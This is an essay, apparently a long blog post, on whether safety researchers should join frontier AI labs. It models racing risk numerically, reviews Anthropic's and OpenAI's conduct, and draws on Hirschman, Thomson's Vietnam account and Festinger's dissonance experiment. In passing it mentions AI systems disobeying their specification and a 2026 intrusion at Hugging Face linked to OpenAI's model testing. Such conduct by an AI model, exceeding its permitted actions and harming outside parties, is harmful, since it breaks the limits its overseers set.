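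Carlsmith also doesn't think his decision depends on whether the company does net good. As a first approximation, joining a harmful organisation does harm, because a new employee strengthens whatever it is already doing, but one person's work can have the opposite effect. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there. He admits that this leaves a question about moral rules against taking part, which he doesn't try to settle in detail. He relies on a reasonably strong intuition about particular people, including Hubinger. This is the weakest step in his essay, because most people readily approve of their friends' jobs.

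His work also has to be useful. He joined to help write the specification of how Claude should behave. He concedes that most of the extinction risk comes from AI systems that disobey their specification, which better wording won't fix. But he still expects some danger from systems that follow a flawed specification, and he thinks his background suits him to the work.

He acknowledges another drawback, which is that Anthropic already employs much of the field's safety talent and he is concentrating it further. Outsiders may also take his presence as an endorsement, so he set out where he disagrees with the company. He arranged to write freely about everything except his own work there, which he needs the company's approval to write about. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted.

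His beliefs are consistent, although one commenter accused him of "tying himself in knots". Someone can think that nobody should build superintelligence yet and also that, since several companies are trying, the most careful of them lowers the risk. Whether it does depends on how large its helpful and harmful effects are.

### What the argument requires, in numbers

Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence first determines what happens to everybody. If one of the less careful labs gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is 30%. If the careful lab does, it is 20%. The careful lab has a 25% chance of being first. With that lab in the race, the total risk is

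0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 30% = 27.5%

Without it, the risk is 30%, so its presence removes 2.5 percentage points, or 200 million expected deaths.

The careful lab also makes the race faster, though. Rivals have one more competitor to beat and one more source of ideas to copy, and investors have another reason to put money into the field. If all this raises everyone's risk by more than 2.5 points, the lab does net harm. More generally, it does net good only if

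x < p × (r − c)

where x is the risk it adds for everyone through racing, p is its chance of being first, r is the rivals' risk and c is its own.

| Chance that the careful lab is first (p) | Careful lab's risk (c) | Rivals' risk (r) | Added risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 30% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 5 points |
| 25% | 28% | 30% | 0.5 points |
| 12.5% | 10% | 30% | 2.5 points |
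| 25% | 80% | 90% | 2.5 points |

Outsiders can roughly estimate a lab's chance of being first from its models, money and computing power, though the order of the leading companies changes often. The two risk figures are personal judgments, since nobody has built a superintelligence. But only the gap between them matters here, and comparing two labs is easier than estimating the risk from either. CA23 (2026) grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique, that Anthropic's models are clearly better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, which is some evidence of a gap. However, Amodei himself writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face one but less severe have happened at Anthropic, and Marks says that no developer has a method that robustly aligns AI. If Marks is right, the careful lab's figure may be nearer 28% than 20%.

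Being careful also takes time. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to spend on safety when it matters most. A lab that has to release or train its next system within weeks can't be much safer than its rivals, whatever its intentions.

The added risk from racing is the hardest figure to estimate, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic in it. Thinking in terms of time gives a sense of scale. If each extra year of preparation lowered everyone's risk by 5 points, a lab that brought superintelligence forward by six months would cancel its whole benefit. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce the risk". He also argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's early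 work if the work brought forward the informative models as much as the dangerous ones, but governments still had less time to prepare.

The calculation leaves out the race to the top, which could matter more than winning. If the careful lab's example lowers its rivals' risk from 30% to 26%, the total risk falls to 24.5% and the lab's benefit rises from 2.5 points to 5.5. The rivals win three times out of four, so lowering their risk by one point does three times as much good as lowering the careful lab's risk by one point. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

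Carlsmith's question about the staff weakens the argument. If Anthropic's safety researchers would otherwise have gone to the other labs and reduced those labs' risk to 28%, Anthropic's existence lowers risk by only half a percentage point.

It is also doubtful that the first lab to build superintelligence would determine what happens to everyone. A less careful company might build its own a month later, and the careful lab's success would protect people only if it somehow prevented that. CA23 argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead to work on alignment, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else. Amodei doesn't describe his strategy in those terms.

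### Whether the founders sped up the race

Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities, citing Amodei's work on OpenAI's early GPT models as an example. For a while Anthropic seemed likely to hold back. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes an old podcast in which Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building far bigger models than other organisations. Today the company competes for the lead. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, connects this change with the belief that keeping Anthropic ahead is itself altruistic.

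Carlsmith replies that Anthropic made real sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, so its reluctance seems to have been sincere. He thinks giving up a sincere reluctance is different from breaking a promise, but he allows that some early investors seem to have understood the reluctance as a commitment. If it was one, he thinks breaking it is a reason to trust the company's other commitments less.

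An employee deciding today can't undo GPT-3, so what matters to her is how much Anthropic will speed up AI development from now on. The history is still a warning, because a company whose leaders once wanted to stay out of the race came to compete for first place, and could cite its rivals' progress at every step. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, and that this draws other companies into both races. He doesn't think this is worthwhile, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

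### An argument available to every lab

OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted a safer alternative to OpenAI. Suppose four companies enter the race one after another. Each believes that it has a 25% chance of winning, and that the risk is 20% if it wins and 30% if another company does. Each admits that its entry will add 1 point to everyone's risk through competition, but still believes that it lowers the overall risk by 1.5 points. If all four are in fact as dangerous as the companies already there, the total risk has risen from 30% to 34%.

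This doesn't prove any particular lab wrong, since one of them may be safer than the others. Even Coxon thought Anthropic more responsible than OpenAI. But good intentions can't show which lab is safer, because people at every lab can find them in themselves and their colleagues. That requires evidence of what each company does when safety is expensive, and outsiders must be able to check it.

The same problem arises between countries. Amodei thinks democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states. An official in Beijing who trusts his own government more than Silicon Valley can reason the same way and will feel just as responsible.

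### No point at which to stop

In the calculation above, the benefit depends on the gap between the labs' risks, not on how large those risks are. A lab that carries an 80% risk of catastrophe lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points if its rivals carry 90%, the same reduction as when it carries 20% and they carry 30%. Someone who reasons only this way will therefore keep building however bad the outlook becomes, as long as a worse competitor is close behind.

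Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. He names no evidence that would change the company's mind, and it could keep believing that safe AI is possible even if it thought it unlikely. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out unilaterally and devote itself to advocacy, or to alignment research that it shares freely. He wishes he were more confident that the company would do it. His essay doesn't specify when that would be, and one reader asked him what conditions he had in mind.

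Other defenders of the labs oppose a unilateral stop without claiming that all is well. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigns that mainly urge companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", according to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who resign from labs and raise the alarm do have an effect.

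A careful lab could write down stopping conditions that follow from its own argument. The case for continuing no longer holds if the lab finds that it is no safer than its rivals, or if those rivals agree to stop. The case is also much weaker once the lab sets the pace for the whole field, because the lab is then causing much of the speed it is responding to.

### Carlsmith's reply to the prisoner's dilemma

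Critics see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, but the danger they create together leaves them all worse off than if none had raced. Some decision theorists hold that a person in this position should follow the policy she would want everyone who reasons like her to follow, because their choices will tend to match hers. On that view, Anthropic should stop, since it would want every lab to stop.

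Carlsmith denies that this follows. Some companies in the race, and others that might join, state beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead regardless of what anyone else did. Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning that would lead Anthropic to stop, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as a decision for them too.

His reply is a good argument against stopping alone and unconditionally. It is much weaker against a public promise to stop if certain named rivals do, with inspections to confirm it. The size of the lead also matters, because if the nearest competitor determined to race is a year behind, the labs ahead of it can agree to pause for several months and stay ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now makes a similar point about China, saying the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

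The race may not be a true prisoner's dilemma. If Carlsmith is right that selfish people would also gain from a delay, a well-informed lab would prefer not to race once it was sure that the others had stopped. The obstacles are then mistrust between labs and disagreement about how dangerous the technology is. Evidence can reduce both, though it would not reduce greed.

### Soares on the duty to change the circumstances

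Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for many years that superintelligence could kill everyone. Posting as So8res (2026), he wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he was not confident whether it is moral to build such a technology because you can do it more safely than the competition. He was confident that if you take on that task, you acquire an even greater responsibility to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*".

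His point is hard for Amodei to dismiss. A junior researcher can reasonably treat the race as something they can't change, but Amodei runs one of the few companies whose speed creates it. Soares complains that he doesn't act as if he is trying to end it. When Anderson Cooper of CNN asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked about whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic. According to Soares, the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

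In Amodei's defence, few chief executives publish essays asking the government to limit what they sell. His company's lobbying was less bold. In October somebody leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. The draft would also have overridden significant parts of state AI law. A month later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal bill in most areas.

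No one can meet the standard of doing "everything in your power." A fairer standard would compare the effort a company puts into changing the race with the effort it puts into winning it. Staff can also apply this standard to themselves. Carlsmith supports capability restraint and hopes to do his part, but he says it isn't the focus of his work.

### Anthropic's conduct

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind the capabilities of its models. The third version, adopted in 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now expects to hold back only if its leaders judge both that it is ahead in the race and that the danger is serious. It argues that the world may end up less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue. Anthropic therefore used the careful-lab argument to remove the one rule that specified when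 the argument no longer applied. Under the new condition, every company in a close race could believe that another was ahead, and possibly none of them would hold back.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Most news coverage called the change a retreat from the company's core safety promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, considers that description oversimplified but not wrong. He argues that going back on promises harms a company even when the promises weren't binding and it had strong reasons.

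In October the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed conduct that he thought contradicted Anthropic's ideals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's answer. Besides the dropped pledge, the list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called the deals and the research ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and conceded that the company could have handled the remark better. He responded with a list of costly choices the company had made: support for California's AI safety law SB 53, strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to a powerful model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly, but thinks Anthropic had to make several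 of them for other reasons.

The remark about second place conflicts with both the arithmetic and the idea of a race to the top. If the careful lab halves its own risk from 20% to 10%, its chance of being first can fall from 25% to 12.5% and it will still reduce the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. A lab that is serious about safety can therefore accept a much lower chance of being first, as long as it uses the time to become safer.

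Two of Anthropic's recent steps fit the argument better. In September it committed to embedded outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and by late November it had begun working with them. The evaluators are meant to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. If they can publish their findings, outsiders will have better evidence than the company's word about whether it is more careful than its rivals.

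The other step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. The announcement came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion. There had been no such delay when rahulxyz complained in September that the labs had done approximately nothing to slow down and were still releasing stronger models.

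Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this almost laughably small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once AI is improving itself, it might need six more generations to reach the most dangerous level, so the waiting periods would add 84 days. Amodei calls the measure a first small step and an experiment, and it would add more time if other companies adopted it. OpenAI has echoed his call for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

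Anthropic has put off the training run until at least January. If the run starts then because the company's security and alignment work has met a standard that the evaluators can confirm, Anthropic will have shown that a careful lab can wait for safety while its rivals continue. If it starts because a competitor has released something better, Anthropic's staff will have good reason to lower their estimate of how much more careful it is than other labs.

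## The argument that staff can change a lab from inside

A safety researcher who concludes that her company is no more careful than its rivals might still justify staying by arguing that she can change it from inside, since that argument concerns only what she can do there herself. But people who say they have influence may mean several things, and evidence of one kind of influence is only weak evidence of the others.

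### Four ways an employee might lower the risk

Marks bases this argument on research. Employees can experiment on models before release and study how training changes them, while most outsiders get only the finished product. This justifies the job only if the work needs that access, the company supplies enough computing power, and developers use the results. A good sign would be a safety method that a lab adopted, or a flaw that researchers found early enough to fix. But outsiders are gaining access. Anyone can download some fairly capable models, and Anthropic has begun to embed outside evaluators, so a researcher should ask whether she could run her experiments elsewhere.

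An employee might instead shape a decision, such as how long to test a model. OpenAI's staff had just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, according to Fortune (2024). An employee who got the company to extend those nine days to thirty would have had influence. She would have to hear of the plan before it was final, and somebody with authority would have to listen to her. To show that she made the difference, she would need a record of what the company intended before she objected. It would not be enough to show that she attended the meeting or agreed with a decision the company would have made anyway.

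Informing outsiders works only if the employee knows something the public doesn't, can pass it on, and reaches people able to act. How many people listen depends partly on luck. Lichtenberg compares three resignation posts with similar messages. Leike's from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, Sharma's in February 2026 drew about 1 million, and Coxon's drew more than 100 million. He attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon wrote. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". His remark shows that the warning got attention, but a law or an inspection that resulted from it would be much better evidence of influence.

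Some staff also hope to be in the right place during a crisis, when one trusted person might stop a disastrous decision. That person would have to recognise the crisis in time, have the standing to stop the decision, and be willing to lose their job over it. Nobody can know in advance whether someone could and would do this, so the best evidence comes from smaller emergencies. The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 isn't encouraging, because people inside OpenAI were slower to understand what was happening than the victim was. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI then paused some training, but it is unclear whether safety staff pressed for that.

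### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to improve it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work.

Managers can easily ignore someone who will never leave, so complaints get much of their force from the threat of exit. But when leaving is too easy, people go without complaining. Hirschman noticed that those who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its best critics. About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Whatever their departures achieved, fewer people remained there to object.

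Staff at a frontier lab can have a lot of influence when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and most of the employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within days. The board couldn't replace hundreds of people at once, so their joint threat was far more powerful than one employee's would have been. A safety researcher who tells herself that she is easily replaceable can't also expect her own threat to leave to have much influence.

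Hirschman also considered organisations that harm everyone, including people who have left. A customer who dislikes a car can buy another make, but leaving his lab made Coxon no less exposed to a dangerous superintelligence. A member of such an organisation may feel that she has to stay to prevent the worst, and feel it more strongly as things get worse. Hirschman thought people usually reasoned this way to excuse opportunism. He grudgingly allowed an exception for organisations capable of catastrophic harm, above all powerful states. Some "spinelessness" among their more enlightened officials might be useful, because it would keep them inside until the crisis came, provided they then found the courage to speak.

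### Thomson's effectiveness trap

Hirschman drew on an account by James Thomson, who had watched officials wait for that moment. Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and then at the White House during the escalation in Vietnam, and left for Harvard in 1966, according to the Overseas Press Club of America. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), which won an award from the club, Thomson asked what had become of the officials who doubted the war.

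Thomson thought many officials had fallen into the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable asset was his reputation for being effective, a mixture of training, style and connections. Opposing the mainstream too often would damage that reputation, so he gave way on one issue to be heard on a later one. He used the same reasoning to avoid resigning, since he might prevent a few bad things by staying. Thomson saw this in young officials and in rich, famous men whose place in history was secure.

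Doubters who did speak were subject to what Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about Vietnam, he became the administration's devil's advocate, and his colleagues asked him from time to time to make his case. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right and the others about having listened, but the escalation went on. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and Thomson admits how much he enjoyed it when his own boss called him his "favorite dove".

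Because the doubters were sincere and understood the war's critics, the White House also sent them to meet delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics and keep those delegations away from busy policymakers. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had grave doubts himself, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for the war. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried but failed to get a question mark added to the title. A lab may have honest reasons for sending its most worried researchers to talk to worried outsiders, but the researchers should notice if this has become most of their influence.

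Hirschman extended Thomson's account, arguing that once someone has the official role of dissenter, colleagues can predict that person's objections and discount them in advance. By accepting the role, the dissenter also gives up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

Thomson's evidence is one participant's memory of a policy that went badly, and he doesn't compare the quiet officials with any who fought harder. He concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. So the essay can't show that the doubters were wrong to stay. But it describes how able people could each have a sensible reason for silence while nobody made the group confront the question.

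### How saved influence goes unspent

A calculation shows why careful people fall into the trap. Suppose a safety researcher can force one confrontation with her company's leaders, after which they will stop listening to her. She has a 30% chance of winning it, and winning this year would remove 1 unit of risk. As the models grow more capable, the amount of risk a win would remove doubles each year. She has an 80% chance of keeping her position each year.

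1. If she speaks now, she removes 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 units on average.
2. If she plans to speak next year, she removes 0.8 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.48 units. Waiting looks better, so she waits.
3. Next year the stakes have doubled, and speaking at once would remove 0.6 units. Waiting one more year would remove 0.96, so she waits again.
4. The comparison comes out the same way every year. She never speaks and removes nothing.

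When a staff member puts off speaking up for another year, the delay is correct if she will speak the following year and worthless otherwise. Waiting looks better than speaking now whenever g × s is greater than 1, where g is how many times larger the stakes will be next year and s is the chance that she will still have her influence. Someone who expects AI to become much more dangerous will therefore nearly always think it better to wait.

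She can avoid this by deciding in advance when she will speak. If she commits to speaking in three years, she can expect to remove 0.8³ × 0.3 × 2³, or about 1.2 units, four times what she would achieve today. An event, such as a release that fails a test she has named, would work as well as a date. Saving influence can therefore be a good plan, but only for someone who has decided when she will use it.

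The calculation keeps her chance of winning at 30%, which is optimistic. Leaders who have heard no objection from her for three years may assume that she agrees with them, and she will have had no practice at confronting them. Small objections also may not use up influence at all. A researcher who is often right about minor things may gain standing by speaking, and would then have no reason to save her influence.

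### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI more intelligent than all humans combined. The company publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to that.

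According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. The promise also covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 5% of that amount would be about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year, and 20% would be 2.5%.

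The team asked through the available channels for extra chips between quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused. It still did some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Five of Kahn's sources thought the problem got worse after the staff revolt that brought Altman back. Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments about resources, had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work. Another source said the shortages had started earlier. If the five are right, the most successful staff campaign at any lab left that lab's safety researchers with less influence.

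Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by appealing to the remaining employees, saying he believed they could "ship" the cultural change OpenAI needed (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said they would strengthen their safety work to match the stakes, with more emphasis on testing current models.

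Pressure from inside failed here, and Leike's public exit didn't save the team. Leike had a senior post, access to frontier models and a public promise from his employer, but he still couldn't get the chips, which shows how heavily research depends on power over decisions. He later joined Anthropic, so his exit may have done more for safety work there than at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

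The same month, Vox reported on the agreement OpenAI required departing employees to sign. According to Kahn, it barred them from ever criticising the company, and OpenAI could take back equity they had already earned if they broke the agreement or even acknowledged that it existed. Employees had been told that they would also lose their equity if they refused to sign. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity.

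Altman backed down quickly once former staff had exposed the terms. He posted that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. He said former employees could come to him directly to have their agreements changed. The terms had stayed in place until then despite any private objections, so publicity most likely explains the change.

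OpenAI reversed its position on the agreements within days but never gave the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. The clause in the agreements was easy to check, hard to defend and easy to remove. Computing power is expensive, and the promise was so vague that outsiders could hardly tell when OpenAI had broken it. Staff who want to use outside pressure will probably achieve more by pointing to a specific document than by making a general complaint about culture.

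Removing the worst terms still did not free people to say everything. In June 2024 a group including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published an open letter about the right to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was about a Microsoft release of GPT-4, and Microsoft disputed the complaint. According to the letter, other agreements still prevented employees from saying more, which may explain why the accusations were so thin.

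### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026 staff at the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" it. A launch-day copy by akrolsmir (2026) lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (posting as thezvi), reproduces a rough count by employer, based on LinkedIn staff numbers.

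| Company | Signatories | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The letter doesn't ask any company to slow down. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So staff were hardly forcing their leaders to change course. A reader of Mowshowitz's post contrasted this letter with the one that brought Altman back, which worked because it pressured the people in charge of the company.

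The order of events also makes it hard to give the letter much credit for what followed. In early June, Anthropic had already called for a global mechanism for pausing, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week before the letter came out. A week after the letter, the labs agreed with the White House on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but officials had been working on the framework for two months and kept it secret, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports. Two nonprofits from outside the labs, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter itself, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

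The letter may still have mattered. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Seeing hundreds of colleagues' names makes an engineer who privately wants a slowdown more likely to say so, because it corrects the false belief that nobody else would refuse. In September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further than the letter, in a statement calling on the labs to agree among themselves on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). That month, however, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reported that Trump administration officials were resisting moves to rein in AI. Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run fits the letter's aims, but by then the breach,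 Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essays had also pushed the company toward slowing down.

The letter's wording shows a whole group making Thomson's trade-off. Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and compared it to engineers saying that good commutes are "not guaranteed" when their bridge may collapse. He wanted it to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that statement but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. That is a fair reason for mild wording in a first letter, but it would be a weaker one in later letters.

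### Whether lab jobs buy silence

Some campaigners for a pause think safety researchers should refuse these jobs. They argue that researchers who join a lab give it talent and a better reputation, become bound by confidentiality agreements, and form friendships with people who depend on the company and also grow reluctant to criticise it. A researcher who never tells the public what she sees and never changes what the company does achieves nothing inside that could outweigh these harms. One campaigner guessed that perhaps one in ten safety-minded recruits would still act on their original purpose when it mattered. Nobody has data on this, and others think the guess is too pessimistic, since many people who took finance jobs in order to donate seem to have kept donating.

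OpenAI's old exit agreements are the best evidence for the critics, because the company was openly using them to try to buy silence. On the other side, Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and he kept his job. Hundreds of others signed the July letter by name. But these people mostly gave opinions about the danger in general, and their chief executives had expressed similar ones. A harder test is whether an employee can publicly call a particular decision by her own company reckless. Almost a quarter of the launch-day signatories withheld their names even though their employers supported the letter, but some may have just wanted privacy.

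The best reply to the critics is that some useful work can only be done inside a lab. Someone has to examine dangerous models before release, and outsiders can't do that unless the company gives them access. Only a person who knows what a lab is secretly running can report it. If every worried researcher refused to join, the labs would still employ people to build the models, but fewer of their staff would recognise a warning sign.

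This argument defends particular jobs better than it defends working at a lab in general. A researcher who tests unreleased models for deception has a good answer to the critics if the company acts on her findings, but the argument is weaker for someone who could do her research on public models. Anyone who stays so that she can blow the whistle if needed should know what information she would release, to whom, and what her contract allows. Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined, when a recruit's threat to go elsewhere is most credible.

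### A ledger of influence

A staff member can't observe what would have happened without her, but she can keep a written record that is more reliable than her memory. She could make three kinds of entry, writing each one on the day of the event, before she knows the outcome. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of entry | What she writes on the day | What she adds later |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | The company plans nine days of testing. I asked for thirty. | It allowed twenty-one. Two colleagues had asked for the same thing. |
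| Objection overruled | I asked for more chips to test for deception. My manager refused because of a product launch. | The tests ran four months late, after release. |
| Objection never raised | I think the risk report plays down a bad result. I kept quiet so that people will listen to me at the policy review in March. | I raised it in March, or I didn't. |

She should record what other people contributed to each success, because otherwise five employees may each take full credit for the same extra week of testing. For research, she should note who used a result and what they did differently because of it. She should also weigh the entries by importance, since ten small changes to a report may matter less than one release she failed to stop.

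Overruled objections aren't necessarily a reason to leave, since they show that she speaks up, and winning a few arguments may be worth losing many. But if she loses every time and her colleagues still warmly encourage her to object, she may be in the same position as George Ball. Objections she never raised are the easiest to forget, so each of those entries needs a date or an event that will prompt her to speak. If March comes and she finds another reason to wait, she should record that reason next to the first.

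People who have left can keep the same kind of record. A former employee may find that her warnings changed a law, or that nobody has asked for her opinion since the week she resigned. She may also have stopped criticising a new employer or funder, and her record should include that silence among the objections she never raised.

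## How people reduce the conflict between belief and action

A researcher who keeps such a ledger still has to interpret it, and she would like to find that she was right to stay. In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed a theory of what people do under this kind of pressure. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962), he wrote that dissonance drives people to change their opinions or behaviour, much as hunger drives them to eat. He added that hunger is easier to deal with, because people can almost always find something to eat. Sometimes they can change neither what they believe nor what they do, and then the discomfort may last a long time.

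### What makes dissonance strong

Two beliefs are dissonant if one, taken alone, would lead a person to expect the opposite of the other. Festinger gave the example of someone who stands in the rain and doesn't get wet. Everybody would find that strange, but other expectations vary from person to person. Most people would struggle to reconcile "this technology may kill everyone" with "I work for a company that builds it". A researcher who has always thought that people worried about the technology should work inside the labs may feel little conflict.

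The strength of dissonance depends on how important the conflicting beliefs are, and on how much else supports what the person is doing. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, expressed this as a ratio. If D is the total weight of everything that conflicts with an act, and C is the total weight of everything that supports it, dissonance depends on

D/(D + C)

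Suppose a safety researcher gives a weight of 6 to the danger of the technology and 2 to her worry that working at the company improves its reputation. Among her reasons to stay, she gives 3 to her pay, 2 to the interest of the work and 3 to the good her research does. D and C are then both 8, so the ratio is 0.5. She can reduce the conflict in four ways.

| Way to reduce dissonance | What the researcher does | New ratio |
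|---|---|---|
| Change the act | She leaves the lab | The old conflict ends, but leaving brings its own |
| Change the belief | She lowers her estimate of the risk, so the danger weighs 3 instead of 6 | 5/13, or 0.38 |
| Add a supporting belief | She comes to think worse of rival labs, which adds 4 to C | 8/20, or 0.40 |
| Make the conflict seem less important | She dwells on the good she does until both worries weigh half as much | 4/12, or 0.33 |

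According to the theory, people change whatever is easiest to change. A researcher can't easily forget who employs her, and she would lose income and friends if she left. Her opinion of what a rival lab would do with a superintelligence in three years is much easier to adjust, because nothing she sees from day to day will contradict it. Agreement from other people also helps reduce the conflict. Many people on a lab's safety team share the same conflict, so anyone who adopts a comforting belief will quickly find colleagues who hold it too.

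### The 1959 experiment

Festinger ran the most famous test of the theory with James Carlsmith (not the Joe Carlsmith now at Anthropic). They recruited 71 male students at Stanford for what they called a study of performance. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time.

The experimenter then told some of the students that his usual assistant was away. He offered them money to stand in and tell the next participant, a young woman who secretly worked for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. Some got $1 and others got $20, worth more than $200 today. Afterwards an interviewer who didn't know how much each student had earned asked what he really thought of the tasks, supposedly for a separate survey by the psychology department. A control group did the tasks and were interviewed but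 never met the woman.

| Average rating, from −5 to +5 | Control | Paid $1 | Paid $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable the tasks were | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Wish to take part in a similar experiment | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The students who got $20 had a good reason to tell a small lie, so they could go on thinking that the tasks were dull. Those who got $1 had barely enough reason, and they came to believe what they had said. If pay made no difference, a gap in enjoyment as large as the one between these groups would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The evidence from the second question is weaker because the answers varied more. Festinger and Carlsmith also recorded the conversations and found that the $1 group argued no more convincingly, so those students hadn't persuaded themselves by trying harder.

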